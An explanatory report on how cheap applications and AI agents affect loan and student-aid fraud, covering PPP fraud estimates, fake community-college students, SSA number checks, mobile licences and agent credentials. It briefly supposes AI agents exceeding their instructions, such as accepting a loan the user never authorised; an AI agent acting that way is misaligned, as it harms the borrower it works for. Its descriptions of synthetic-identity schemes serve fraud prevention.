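A loan form probably takes the honest nurse longer than it takes a practised fraudster, so it doesn't work in quite this way. The effort discourages fraud mainly because fraudsters have to submit many applications for each one that succeeds. Suppose each application takes $50 worth of effort. If lenders approve half of the nurse's applications, she needs two on average, so her loan takes $100 worth of effort. A fraudster with a 1% success rate needs 100 applications and spends $5,000, the entire proceeds. At $1 per application, the nurse spends $2 and the fraudster $100.

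Honest applicants outnumber fraudsters, so they bear most of the burden of a costly application. In the queue example, cutting the cost of applying from $50 to $1 saves the 99,000 honest applicants about $4.9 million worth of time, but lets through 450 more frauds, which cost the lender about $2.3 million. On those numbers, keeping the higher cost wastes more than it saves, even before counting honest people who gave up and never applied. Fraud losses would exceed the savings if there were more than about 20,400 fraudulent applications. The savings also go to borrowers, while the losses fall on lenders, who may recover them by charging higher interest. Governments faced the same trade-off during the pandemic, when they made relief loans quick to apply for.

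Galdin and Silbert found a similar offset. In their simulation, the total benefit to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing applications. This result may not apply to loan fraud, because the weaker workers could still do some of the jobs, while a fraudster repays nothing.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that the correlation between a tailored cover letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52% after the same website introduced an AI writing tool. Employers partly made up for this by relying more on workers' job histories, which are harder to produce on demand.

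A lender can look for checks that are easy for an honest person to pass but hard for a fraudster, such as a good liveness check. A longer form would take more of an honest applicant's time but hardly any of an AI agent's.

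## What happened when earlier programmes made applying fast and cheap?

Mass applications for public money began well before AI agents were common. In 2020 and 2021 the US government backed millions of pandemic loans to small businesses that applied through short online forms. Fake students have also enrolled at colleges, especially in California, to collect financial aid. In both cases easy applications were only one cause of the fraud, and the public bore most of the losses.

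### Pandemic business loans

The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) ran from April 2020 to mid-2021 and paid out about $793 billion in 11.5 million loans. A business applied to a private lender, which collected a fee for making the loan. The federal government guaranteed the loan and forgave it if the borrower spent the money on wages and other approved costs. A loan could cover two and a half months of pay, counting at most $100,000 a year per worker, so a one-person business could usually borrow up to $20,833.

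The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency in charge, also lent about $405 billion directly through a separate disaster loan programme. In *Protecting the Integrity of the Pandemic Relief Programs* (2023), SBA acknowledges that many of its usual controls disappeared in 2020. A law stopped it from checking applications against tax records. It also failed to use the Treasury's Do Not Pay system, which lists people and businesses that may be ineligible for federal money. More than 57,000 loans worth $3.6 billion went to recipients in that system.

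### How three researchers looked for suspicious loans

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared the SBA's public list of PPP loans with other databases. They used four main indicators of a suspicious loan:

- A company was missing from state business registers, or its dates there broke the programme's rules.
- Several loans went to businesses at the same home address.
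- The loan implied unusually high pay for the industry and area.
- The borrower had claimed a very different number of jobs when applying for a disaster loan advance.

The last indicator works because the two programmes gave applicants incentives to lie in different ways. The advance paid more to businesses with more employees, up to $10,000. *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* (2022) reports that many borrowers claimed ten employees on the advance form but only themselves on the PPP form. No single indicator proves fraud. For example, two honest businesses can have the same home address.

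The researchers flagged 1.41 million loans worth $64.2 billion. They flagged 12% of all loans and 23% of those from online lenders, according to *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes*, an article from the McCombs School of Business at their university. The total rose to $117.3 billion when they used a looser test for high pay and counted loans in excess of the number of known businesses. Griffin also told Congress that online lenders' loans were 6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent. The flagged shares imply a ratio of only about three, so the higher figure probably comes from a stricter test.

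The researchers then checked their indicators against outside data. An early draft, Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), describes searching criminal records for a random sample of 150,000 loans to individuals. In the later version, online lenders' borrowers were more than 3.4 times as likely as other borrowers to have a felony record, and borrowers with flagged loans were also more likely to have one. The researchers also used census data and found that 39.3% of online lenders' loans were in a county and industry where loans outnumbered the businesses the census had counted. One cluster consisted of 938 loans, all for $20,000, to supposed crop farms in downtown Chicago.

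Dominitz (2022) argues in *Using Metrics of Potential Misreporting to Assess the Extent of PPP Fraud* that these indicators unfairly single out very small businesses. Blueacorn, an online company that processed PPP applications, paid for the paper. At Blueacorn's partner lenders, over 90% of borrowers gave a home address and about 99.8% reported a single job, compared with 35% at traditional banks. A rule change in March 2021 also let self-employed people base their loans on gross income. A taxi driver who took $100,000 in fares and kept $40,000 after costs could then legitimately borrow as if earning $100,000.

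Griffin testified that the gap between online and traditional lenders persisted within every type of borrower and after controlling for other loan characteristics. That answers part of the objection, but Dominitz is right that nobody knows how many flagged loans were fraudulent or how many fraudulent loans were not flagged. The study's totals also changed between drafts, from $76 billion to $81.4 billion and then to $68.9 billion. Griffin also has an interest in the subject because he owns a firm that investigates financial fraud. The study gives good evidence that some lenders had much worse loans than others, but weaker evidence of how much money fraudsters took.

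### Why official estimates differ so much

The SBA's inspector general, its independent watchdog, estimated in June 2023 that more than $200 billion, at least 17% of the money in the two programmes, had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers. About $136 billion of this was in disaster loans and $64 billion in PPP loans. The PPP figure is close to the researchers' main estimate, but the inspector general used other signs, such as shared internet addresses and bank accounts, so the two may not have flagged the same loans.

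The SBA objected that a warning sign, like the beep of an airport metal detector, is only a reason to look further. Its own screening had flagged over $400 billion across four relief programmes. After staff had carried out more than 3.4 million reviews, the agency expected to classify $36 billion as likely fraud.

| Estimate | Programmes | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBA inspector general | PPP and disaster loans | Over $200 billion | Loans with signs of possible fraud |
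| Griffin and colleagues, main estimate | PPP | $64.2 billion | Loans with at least one of four indicators |
| Griffin and colleagues, wider estimate | PPP | $117.3 billion | The same, with a looser pay test and loans in excess of census counts |
| SBA | Four relief programmes | $36 billion | Likely fraud after review, including a projection for unfinished reviews |

The SBA is right that a flagged loan may be legitimate. But a reviewer can clear a fraudulent loan if the forged documents are good enough, and the agency had an obvious interest in a low figure. *Improved Controls Needed for Referring Likely Fraud in SBA's Pandemic Loan Programs* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, found weaknesses in how the agency passed suspected cases to investigators. The true amount is probably between $36 billion and $200 billion.

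The sources also seem to give different dates for the fraud. The SBA dates 86% of it to the first nine months of the pandemic, while Griffin and colleagues found that suspicious lending by online lenders in 2021 was four times its level at the start. Both can be true because the SBA counted dollars and included disaster loans, whereas Griffin and colleagues studied PPP loans, and online lenders' share of those grew from under 5% in the first round to over 80% by May 2021. But the earlier date also suited the SBA's leaders in 2023, because they had not taken over until 2021.

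### Cheap applications or bad incentives?

Lenders could hardly have handled 11.5 million loans in just over a year without the online forms. But the programme gave them little reason to look closely at those loans. They earned about $46 billion in fees, an average of roughly $4,000 per loan, and the government took the loss if a borrower turned out to be a fraud. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that this guarantee left lenders no incentive to review the risks carefully.

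The Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, a House of Representatives panel, found in company records that Blueacorn took more than $1 billion in fees and spent $8.6 million on fraud prevention, about $5 for each of the 1.7 million loans it reviewed. Managers told reviewers that each application should take less than 30 seconds. At Kabbage, another online lender, a risk manager told staff that "the risk here is not ours – it is SBA's risk". Kabbage cut its fraud review teams by about half between May and June 2020, while fraud was surging.

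Some online lenders did much better under the same rules. Square and Intuit had among the lowest rates of suspicious loans, and many of their borrowers were already customers. Bluevine had a lot of fraud at first, but incidents fell steeply after its partner, Celtic Bank, pressed it to add new software and manual reviews. These companies also took applications online and had the same government guarantee, so online applications and the guarantee did not make a high fraud rate inevitable.

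Missing checks are a more likely cause of the fraud in the disaster loans than lender fees, which played no part because the SBA made those loans itself. The inspector general counted about a third of the disaster loan money as potentially fraudulent, compared with 8% for PPP. In 2021 the SBA launched two relief funds with more controls from the start, and it estimated fraud at 0.75% in the fund for restaurants and 0.33% in the one for live venues. Those funds were also urgent and gave away public money. But they were much smaller and served industries where it is fairly easy to confirm that a business exists, so the controls may not fully explain the lower fraud rates.

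The emergency deadline was a reason to drop checks in April 2020, but it is a weak explanation for the suspicious loans made a year later. Griffin reported that such loans reached 25% of online lenders' PPP loans in the last month of the programme, after the SBA had restored some of its screening. Nobody has isolated the effect of easy applications, which would require comparing two similar programmes that differed only in how long the form took to complete.

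### Fake students at California's community colleges

Community colleges accept nearly everyone, and many of their courses have been online since the pandemic. A fraudster applies with a stolen identity, enrols in an online class and requests federal aid. The college deducts tuition from the aid and pays the rest to the "student" for living costs. Community colleges charge little tuition, so more of the money reaches the fraudster. Blake (2026) explains in *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* that the owner of the identity may find out only when a student loan appears on their credit report.

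California's 116 community colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Fortune (2025). These led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments and at least $11.1 million in aid that the colleges couldn't recover. Fraudulent applications made up 31.4% of the total that year. The share was about 20% in 2021 and 34% in spring 2025, according to CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* (2026).

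The losses were tiny compared with the number of attempts, at about $9 per fraudulent application or $50 per suspected enrolment. That $9 wouldn't pay for an hour's work, so under the break-even rule it is hard to see why people would send so many applications unless each one cost them almost nothing. Even in the worst months, fraudsters received less than 1% of all aid paid to the system's students.

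The colleges are better evidence than the PPP of the effect of cheap applications, because in 2024 there was no emergency deadline and no middleman earning thousands of dollars per approval. Other causes remain, since the aid was public money and the colleges' open admissions made it harder for them to turn people away. Not all the attempts were automated, either. Teachers and aid officers told CalMatters that some of the more sophisticated scams now involve real people posing as students, though administrators had long assumed that bots were responsible.

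The problem extends beyond California. In November 2026 an FBI official said the bureau knew of 830,000 fraudulent student aid accounts and more than $130 million in stolen aid, Blake reports. That is about $157 per account. This average can't be compared with the California figure, because many fraudulent college applicants never applied for aid.

### What the new checks achieved

In 2025 the colleges' governing board voted to require identity verification for every student, and the federal education department told colleges to see applicants' identity documents, for example on a video call. Many colleges also bought software that looks for suspicious applications. Reported losses then fell by roughly 72%. Fraudsters took nearly $5.6 million in federal aid and over $900,000 in state aid between January and March 2025. In spring 2026 the colleges reported losing just under $1.5 million in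 federal aid and about $330,000 in state aid. In the Los Rios district around Sacramento, the share of applications that staff suspected of fraud fell from 64% to about 12%.

Better filtering of applications, the new software and more manual review are likelier explanations for that fall than mandatory identity checks, which weren't due to start until 1 July 2026. Voluntary checks may have contributed, but only about half of students were verifying their identity in May. A new federal screening process had started only in April. Some fraudsters may also have moved to other states, or become harder to detect and so gone unreported.

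Claims about prevented fraud are even less reliable. The education department said in April 2026 that it had stopped more than $171 million of fraud in California, about 15 times what the colleges had reported losing in 2024. A state official said the federal policy had made no difference because most colleges were already doing what it required. The chief executive of N2N, which sells fraud-detection software to the colleges, told CalMatters there was "no basis for those numbers" and estimated that his product had prevented $34 million. If a college blocks the same fraudster ten times, that may count as ten prevented frauds, so both figures could be much higher than the amount fraudsters would have stolen.

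A video call can also fail to expose a fake student. Staff in San Diego spoke to a suspected fake whose identity card looked valid and matched the face on the screen. They remained suspicious because the person's internet address jumped between Nairobi and Virginia. TechSpot's *"Ghost students" stole millions in federal aid* (2026) reports that federal investigators also relied on unusual patterns, in their case in student aid data, which led to charges against five people and the seizure of more than $750,000 in cryptocurrency.

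### The cost to real students

Fake students took places that real ones wanted. At one college in the San Francisco Bay Area, a 50-place online class filled within minutes and another 100 joined the waiting list, but only six turned out to be real students, according to ABC30's *Ghost Students*. Lecturers had to identify the fake students before they could give the places to anyone else.

The checks also had drawbacks. *Some Cal State students got financial aid decisions a lot later* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that updated federal fraud protections delayed aid notices by several weeks in 2026 for some students at California State University, a separate system from the community colleges. That is a serious delay for someone deciding whether they can afford to enrol. The community colleges had trouble verifying applicants under 18, which helped delay their identity requirement. The California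 State Auditor set out to examine whether the colleges' tools could shut out legitimate students, but the published loss figures don't count people wrongly turned away.

The colleges considered an application fee of up to $10 and dropped the idea when fraud declined. In 2024, a $10 fee would have cost fraudsters $12 million for their 1.2 million applications, more than the $11.1 million they took. But it would also have cost honest applicants about $26 million for their roughly 2.6 million applications, more than twice what the fraudsters took, and some honest applicants would presumably not have applied.

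### What carries over to a private lender

The PPP's fraud rate is a poor guide to the fraud rate of a lender that risks its own money. The lender in the earlier example did best by refusing anyone whose chance of being a fraudster was above 4.8%. A PPP lender that earned a fee on every loan and bore none of the losses had no such limit. It also got little feedback, because the government forgave over 90% of the suspicious loans, whereas a private lender starts to see missed payments within a month or two.

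Private lending can have a weaker version of the same problem, though. An online platform may earn a fee for each loan while a partner bank or investors take most of the risk. Bluevine's experience suggests that such a platform can improve quickly if its partner insists, so it matters how they divide the losses.

Fraudsters using AI agents will probably still look for the easiest lender, much as they did with PPP loans. Police recorded members of Florida drug gangs discussing which PPP websites worked, and one said that "everybody in the hood" was using Womply, an online company. Womply and Blueacorn together handled nearly a third of the PPP loans funded in 2021. AI agents could speed up the search by trying many lenders at once. A private lender with weak checks could therefore see a surge in fraud even if fraud across the market barely changed.

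Checks against independent records should also help private lenders, but a private company may not be able to freely search the tax records and Treasury data that the SBA could eventually use. Square and Intuit had already dealt with many of their borrowers for years, so a lender that mostly serves strangers can't copy them.

College staff also had to sort through fake applications, as a lender's staff would, but an open-admission college can't refuse applicants who look doubtful as easily as a lender can.

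## Would stronger proof of identity stop fabricated applicants?

California's colleges responded to fake students by deciding to verify everyone's identity. Lenders already verify identity, but often by comparing an applicant's details with a credit bureau's file, which a patient fraudster may have created. A lender can instead check those details against government records. The Social Security Administration (SSA) has a record of the name and birth date that belong to each Social Security number, and each state records whom it has licensed to drive.

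### Asking the agency that issued the number

Congress ordered SSA in 2018 to build an electronic service for checking these details. SSA launched the electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification service (eCBSV) in June 2020 to reduce synthetic identity fraud, according to GAO's *Actions Needed to Help Ensure Success of Electronic Verification Service* (2024).

The lender, or a company working for it, sends SSA the applicant's name, birth date and Social Security number. SSA answers "yes" if all three match its records and "no" if they don't, according to its *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*. A "no" also shows which items didn't match, and SSA flags anyone its records show as dead. SSA's *Addendum to the Supporting Statement* says that SSA began identifying the mismatched items on 31 May 2025 and that financial companies had asked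 for this.

The applicant must first consent by signing on paper or on screen. SSA's template names the lender and allows one check within a set number of days. The lender keeps the signed consent for five years and doesn't send it to SSA.

A check against SSA's records should return a "no" for a synthetic identity that combines a child's Social Security number with an invented name. It should also return a "no" for an identity built on a number the government hasn't issued, as the New Jersey ring did for many of its 7,000 invented people. Years of on-time payments wouldn't change the result, because SSA's records don't depend on what lenders report.

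A thief who has the victim's correct name, birth date and Social Security number will get a "yes" and can sign the consent as the victim. SSA's *Supporting Statement for Electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV)* acknowledges that a match does not prove people are who they claim to be.

eCBSV sometimes returns a "no" for honest people. SentiLink's *An analysis of eCBSV mismatches* reports that the first company to use the service called its mismatch rate relatively high. Independent figures are unlikely soon, because SSA's user agreement now forbids companies to publish research on the results.

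*Numident Verification Systems* (2026), an audit by SSA's inspector general, suggests how these errors can happen. It found that four of SSA's other matching systems had failed to match 9% of 13.9 billion transactions over five years. The auditors picked 30 failures and concluded that better matching rules could have resolved all of them. Some involved a slightly different spelling of a first name or only half of a double surname. The auditors didn't choose the 30 at random or examine eCBSV, so the audit gives no error rate for lenders. But people with double surnames could plausibly have the same trouble with eCBSV.

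Even a low error rate would produce many false alarms. If 500 of 100,000 applicants are synthetic and 2% of the honest ones fail to match, the lender gets about 1,990 false alarms, or about four for each synthetic identity. The note about which item failed can help the lender sort them. A different surname with the right birth date might mean the applicant has married, while a wrong name and a wrong birth date together look much more suspicious. The lender may not tell the applicant which item failed, though. This stops fraudsters from correcting their guesses, but it also means the nurse might never learn that her agent had copied a shortened first name from her payslip.

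SSA's records also contain errors. The agency said in October 2026 that it had added 17 million missing dates of death, among other corrections. Someone using a dead person's number should now be easier to catch, but a living person whom SSA wrongly marks as dead could have trouble borrowing. *SSA 'corrects' millions of Social Security Number database files* (Robles, 2026) reports that at least one group had raised concerns about the work.

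### Why so few lenders' applications go through it

The price seems too low to explain why lenders don't check everyone. SSA's *Notice of Tier Fee Decrease* (2025) lists a fee of $5,100 a year for up to 10,000 checks, or 51 cents each if a company uses them all. A platform with Upstart's volume of about 8.4 million requests a year would pay $3.2 million, or 38 cents per check. If one request in 200 used a synthetic identity, the platform would spend about $76 to find each one, while Equifax puts the average loss on a synthetic identity at $13,000. Other checks would have caught many of those applicants anyway, but the comparison still favours using the service.

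The fees should fall further. They currently help cover $25.5 million in unrecovered costs from earlier years, which SSA expects to finish recovering by the end of fiscal year 2027. Running the service costs only about $4 million a year.

In fiscal year 2024, 21 companies used eCBSV for 58 million checks. Some of these companies are service providers that submit requests for many lenders, so more than 21 lenders are involved. SSA expects 68 million to 77 million checks a year in the future. Even the higher figure is less than a fifth of the roughly 400 million applications of all kinds that SentiLink covered in its two latest half-year reports. GAO found no significant growth in the number of subscribers up to December 2023.

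Lenders may be more worried about the extra step for customers and the staff time spent on false alarms. SSA estimates that reading and signing the consent takes three minutes, which is a long time for an online lender that promises a quick decision. A lender could reduce both problems by checking only applicants who seem suspicious, but a well-built synthetic identity is designed to avoid suspicion.

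### Looking for traces of a life

A synthetic identity may have an excellent credit file but hardly any other history. TransUnion studied these gaps in 2025. According to its press release, carried by FF News, between 30% and 50% of synthetic identities had no known relatives and no vehicle registrations, and an identity with these gaps was up to seven times as likely to be synthetic. Missing voter and property records were also warning signs. None of the synthetic identities had an open bankruptcy, but this is of little use because hardly any honest borrowers have one either.

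If 0.5% of all applicants are synthetic, a sevenfold difference means that only about 3.4% of those with the warning sign would be. The rest would be real people, such as a recent immigrant who rents a flat and takes the bus, or a 19-year-old who grew up in care. TransUnion's head of fraud, Steve Yin, said that it isn't possible to tell from these traces alone whether someone is real.

TransUnion therefore combines them with many other signals in a model. Biometric Update's *Catching synthetic identities by sifting through clues in public data* reports that 85.6% of the identities the model flags are synthetic. The other 14.4% are real people, who have to go through extra checks. The model rated 0.19% of credit accounts as high risk. At that rate, it would flag about 53,000 of the roughly 28 million personal loans Americans take out each year, including about 7,700 taken out by real people.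 A large share of those people would probably have thin records, which already make them hard for lenders to assess.

These are the seller's figures, and they don't measure how many synthetic identities the model misses. TransUnion said that about 80% of customers whose debts lenders had charged off received a high synthetic score, which is hard to believe as reported. If only 0.19% of accounts are high risk, then at most about 0.24% of accounts could have been charged off. That is far too few when more than 4% of personal-loan borrowers are at least 60 days behind. The 80% presumably describes a narrower group.

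An applicant flagged by mistake needs to know why. *TransUnion adds synthetic identity fraud, credit washing risk scores* (McConvey, 2026) reports that TransUnion launched another synthetic identity score in October 2026, which is meant to help lenders explain refusals under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. An explanation gives a real person something to challenge, although a reason such as "we found no relatives" is hard to disprove.

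### How a verifiable digital credential works

A verifiable digital credential is identity data that the issuer has signed, that works only with a particular device, and that the holder unlocks with a PIN or biometric. The main US example is the mobile driver's licence, which follows the international standard ISO/IEC 18013-5. *Digital Identities—Mobile Driver’s License (mDL)* (Choong, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft guide from NIST, the US standards agency, describes how banks could use these licences.

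The nurse asks her state to issue a digital version of her driving licence for her phone. The state confirms, often remotely, that she is the licence holder and sends the data to a wallet, an app that stores credentials.

**Signature.** The state's computer adds a random value to each item, such as her name or photograph, and turns the result into a short code called a hash. The random value prevents anyone from working out her birth date from its hash by trying every possible date. The state then signs the list of hashes with a private key, a secret number that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce a new one. Changing one letter of her name would change its hash, which would no longer match the signed list.

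**Binding to the device.** The phone has its own private key, designed never to leave it. The state includes the phone's public key in the data it signs, so a thief who copied the licence file couldn't use it without the phone's private key.

**Unlocking.** The nurse uses her face, her fingerprint or a PIN to let the wallet use the licence.

**Presentation.** The lender's website requests certain items, and the phone shows her who is asking and for what. If she agrees, the wallet sends those items with their random values and the state's signed list. It can leave out her height and eye colour. The phone also signs this exchange with its private key, so an eavesdropper can't replay the response to another lender.

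To verify the licence, the lender's software recalculates the hashes, checks both signatures and makes sure that the licence hasn't expired. The software needs the state's public key but doesn't have to contact the state. A trust service can collect these keys from many states so that each bank doesn't have to.

The best system in the government's tests of document inspection still accepted 0.88% of fakes. To forge a mobile licence, though, a fraudster would need a state's private key, which no image model can supply. This protection is mathematical, so it doesn't depend on how much work the fraudster puts in.

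But the licence doesn't contain a Social Security number, so the bank in NIST's design still has to collect it separately. A man with a ruined credit history could present his own valid licence and then enter a child's number, creating a synthetic identity. The lender could detect the mismatch with eCBSV, so the two checks work better together.

### What US regulators permit

On 8 September 2026 FinCEN and the staff of four other financial regulators published answers to common questions about these credentials. They said the CIP Rule "neither requires nor prohibits" relying on government-issued ones. A bank can treat an unexpired mobile licence as it would a plastic one if its written procedures allow this and it has the technology to read the data. The credential must show nationality or residence and include a photograph or similar safeguard. The bank must weigh any signs of fraud before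 deciding that it knows who the customer is.

The answers are stricter about credentials from private companies. A bank can use one, but it is responsible for making sure that the company authenticates people as carefully as the bank would. The OCC, which supervises national banks, noted in *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) that the guidance also applies to community banks.

The guidance removes one reason for banks to hesitate, since they no longer have to guess whether examiners will accept a mobile licence. But it creates no new duties, so banks that prefer photos of physical cards can keep using them.

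### What NIST built, and who has a mobile licence

NIST's project brought together banks including JPMorgan Chase, Capital One and Wells Fargo, several state licensing agencies, and technology companies such as Google and Microsoft. They built a fictitious bank in a laboratory from products already on sale. A customer could use a mobile licence to apply for an account, set up online access, and later approve a risky transaction.

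The demonstration showed that the parts can work together, but it didn't involve real applicants, so it didn't measure how much fraud a bank would prevent or how many honest customers would give up. Choong and colleagues also found that states issue the licences inconsistently, that the technical standards for presenting them online are still fragmented, and that banks want better assurance that the wallet app is trustworthy. According to the guide, a bank should expect the assessment alone to take several years.

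People also have little reason to get a mobile licence until banks and other important services accept it, and banks don't want to pay for the technology until more customers have one. The draft says that "millions of Americans" hold mobile licences and that many states are moving from pilots to full service. But the country has more than 230 million licensed drivers, so even 20 million mobile licences would cover fewer than one in ten.

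A European Union regulation adopted in 2024 requires each member state to offer its residents a free digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Banks and other private companies that must use strong authentication have to accept the wallet about a year later, if the customer wants to use it. Companies that request data from the wallet must register and state what they intend to ask for. The requirement to accept the wallet should keep banks from waiting until it is widely used, but people remain free not to use it, so European lenders will still need another way to identify them.

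### Which frauds would these checks stop?

| Applicant | SSA match | Public-record traces | Mobile licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | Usually fails | Often missing | Hard to get without deceiving a state |
| Thief with a victim's correct details | Passes | Normal | Needs the victim's phone and PIN, or a licence issued to the wrong phone |
| Real person helping a gang | Passes | Normal | Passes |
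| Real person who stacks loans or inflates income | Passes | Normal | Passes |

A ring that wanted 7,000 invented borrowers with mobile licences would have to get 7,000 false licences from state agencies. Software could fill in the forms, but the ring would still have to satisfy each state's requirements for documents, photographs and appointments. This moves the difficult part of the fraud from the lender to the state. The state with the weakest checks then matters a great deal, because a lender that accepts licences from every state will trust a false one as much as a genuine one. NIST's project didn't cover how states issue the physical cards.

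Stolen details become less useful too, since a data breach exposes the nurse's Social Security number but not the private key in her phone. A thief could still steal the phone and learn the PIN, though the state can cancel the credential remotely if she reports the phone lost. He could also persuade the state to put her licence on his own phone, or trick her into approving a request. The browser would show her which website sent the request, but that only helps if she reads it.

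These protections are weaker when the identity's owner cooperates with the fraud. Someone willing to act as a "stooge", as in the Hong Kong cases, would presumably unlock a phone for the gang. A mobile licence would still have stopped the gangs from putting one person's face on many stolen cards, because the signed photograph can't be altered. Each stooge could supply only one identity, so a gang would need to recruit more people.

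The man who borrowed $90,000 in a day would pass all of these checks six times. A mobile licence might even make applying easier for him, because Choong and colleagues list less typing among its benefits. The lenders would be certain who he was but still wouldn't know about each other. The licence also wouldn't reveal that he had lied about his salary.

Like a selfie check, the unlocking step alerts the nurse that her agent is applying for something but doesn't show that she agreed to the terms.

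### The applicants who can't or won't use one

A lender that accepts mobile licences will still have to serve people without them. If it lets them upload a picture of a plastic card instead, fraudsters will choose the upload. The new check then does little to protect honest people, because a thief can use the upload to apply in someone's name even if that person has a mobile licence.

As more honest applicants use a mobile licence, those without one can also look more suspicious. The lender in the earlier example has 99,000 honest applicants and 1,000 fraudsters a month. If no fraudster can get a mobile licence and 10% of the honest applicants use one, the share of fraudsters among the remaining applicants rises only from 1% to 1.1%. If 80% use one, it rises to about 4.8%. At that point, on the costs assumed earlier, the lender does best to refuse an applicant without a mobile licence unless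 something else in the application counts in her favour.

A voluntary credential could therefore become close to compulsory without anyone deciding that it should. The people left out would include those who can't afford a recent smartphone, those whose state doesn't offer a mobile licence, and those who don't want one. Lenders could avoid some of this by offering a different strong check, such as a branch visit or a video call. Those cost more, and the fake student in San Diego shows that a video call can fail. A lender could also use the weaker route but start with a small loan to limit its loss if the applicant doesn't exist.

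Privacy depends on which check the lender uses. Public-record checks search for an applicant's relatives and property, often in data that brokers have gathered without asking her. eCBSV requires her consent, but SSA receives a request each time a lender checks her. A mobile licence can reveal the least, since she chooses what to share and the lender doesn't have to tell the state that she wants a loan. The CIP Rule still requires the lender to collect her name, address and birth date, so she can't withhold much that matters. If an outside company verifies the licence, her data also passes through that company's computers. Partly for this reason, banks with enough resources told NIST that they increasingly preferred to run the software themselves.

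### Companies and their owners

Stronger proof of identity does less to protect small-business loans, because a company has no face to check and a fraudster can register a real company, with an AI agent doing much of the paperwork. eCBSV and mobile licences can confirm the identity of the person behind a company, but not that the company does any business.

A rule that FinCEN adopted in 2016 requires banks to identify a company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. WilmerHale summarises three changes to the rule that FinCEN proposed on 17 November 2026. The first would write into the rule an existing FinCEN order that spares banks from collecting the owners' details again each time the same company opens another account. The second would let banks ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justified it. The third would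 ban banks from identifying owners by individual taxpayer numbers, which the tax authority issues to people who can't get a Social Security number.

The first change saves honest companies some repetition and probably weakens security only slightly, provided that the bank identified the owners properly the first time and notices if the ownership changes. It also makes the first check more important, because a false owner who passes it could open further accounts with less scrutiny.

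The proposed ban on taxpayer numbers might help against synthetic identities, because SSA can confirm only Social Security numbers, so banks can't use eCBSV to check an owner who supplies a taxpayer number. But many people with taxpayer numbers run genuine businesses, and the ban would make it harder for them to open an account. The proposal's stated purpose is also broader than fraud. It follows the executive order of May 2026, which emphasised the risks of lending to people without permission to work. WilmerHale warns banks to be careful about asking for immigration details, because Congress, state authorities or a later administration might examine their reasons.

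Neither change would do much to stop a gang that pays a real person to be listed as a company's owner. That person would have a genuine Social Security number and could answer all the bank's questions truthfully except the one about who controls the company. The public can comment on the proposal until 19 January 2027.

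## Can a lender tell an honest borrower's agent from a fraudster's?

Stronger proof of identity can show a lender that the nurse is real, but not whether she told an agent to apply or what she allowed it to accept. The agent could carry that information in a message signed by a company the lender trusts. Several companies, including a credit bureau, are building such credentials under the name Know Your Agent. These should help with agents that exceed their instructions, but they do much less to identify borrowers who never plan to repay.

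### Why detecting automation doesn't detect fraud

Suppose the nurse asks her agent to compare twenty lenders. Within minutes it opens their websites from the same data centre and pastes her details into each form. A thief trying her stolen details at the same lenders would produce almost the same activity. Skyfire, a company that issues credentials for agents, acknowledges that an honest customer's agent shows the usual warning signs of a bot, including its request rate, behaviour and browser fingerprint.

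A lender might have 99,000 honest applicants and 1,000 fraudsters a month, with 30% of the honest applicants and 60% of the fraudsters using agents. A perfect detector of agents would flag 29,700 honest people and 600 fraudsters, so 98% of the people it flagged would be honest. It would also miss the 400 fraudsters who filled in the form themselves.

Whether the lender should refuse agents anyway depends on how many honest people use them. Under the costs assumed earlier, refusing an applicant saves the lender money when the chance of fraud is above 4.8%. For an otherwise average applicant, using an agent signals that much risk only if fraudsters are at least about five times as likely as honest people to use one. If every fraudster used an agent, refusing agents would save money only while fewer than about 20% of honest applicants used them. A ban could therefore save a lender money at first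 but start losing it money as agents become common.

### Ban agents, register them or ignore them

A lender could block every agent it detects. This simple rule would stop an agent from accepting a loan its user didn't want, and it would slow down any fraudster who couldn't get round it. But fraudsters have much more reason than honest people to disguise their agents, so a ban would mainly affect honest people. Bot detectors also vary widely in how many agents they catch, as the earlier tests showed. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for signing in to websites, warns that aggressive bot-blocking could lock out well-behaved agents. People who struggle with long forms, for example because of a disability, would lose the most.

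A lender could instead admit only registered agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recommends this policy to organisations in general. The lender could cut off a bad operator, or it could act more narrowly. *Using KYAPay Tokens* (Agarwal, Jones and Thumma, 2026) describes credentials that would let a website block one person, one agent or a whole platform, so it could shut out a single fraudster without blocking the platform's other users.

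But the lender would still have to find the unregistered agents that use its public form, so this policy relies on the same detectors as a ban. Registration may also prove little. The proposal in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that attackers can register valid agent identities at negligible cost. A registry with higher fees or stricter checks would keep out more fraudsters, but also more small companies and people who run their own agents.

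The remaining policy is to judge the principal regardless of whether an agent was used. If a thief applies in the nurse's name, a good liveness check works just as well whether the thief or an agent filled in the form. The lender has to examine the principal anyway. Gong (2026) points out in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that software can't simply appear as a customer in traditional finance, because someone must first pass identity and money-laundering checks. This policy also spares honest people from bot detectors' mistakes.

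However, a lender that ignores the tool loses useful information. If one company's agent keeps confusing take-home pay with income before tax, a lender that doesn't record which agent it dealt with may take months to notice. It also can't tell whether the nurse authorised a loan or only a comparison of rates.

Judging the applicant behind the agent is still the best basis for deciding whether to lend. A lender can also use a credential that records what the applicant authorized the agent to do, as long as it doesn't treat everyone without a credential as a suspect.

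### A loan application with a signed grant of authority

South distinguishes delegation from impersonation. An agent that signs in with the nurse's password impersonates her, and the lender's records show only the nurse. With delegation, the agent presents a token, a short piece of signed data that names both the nurse and the agent. South's examples come mostly from workplace software and online shopping, but a lender could adapt the design for loan applications.

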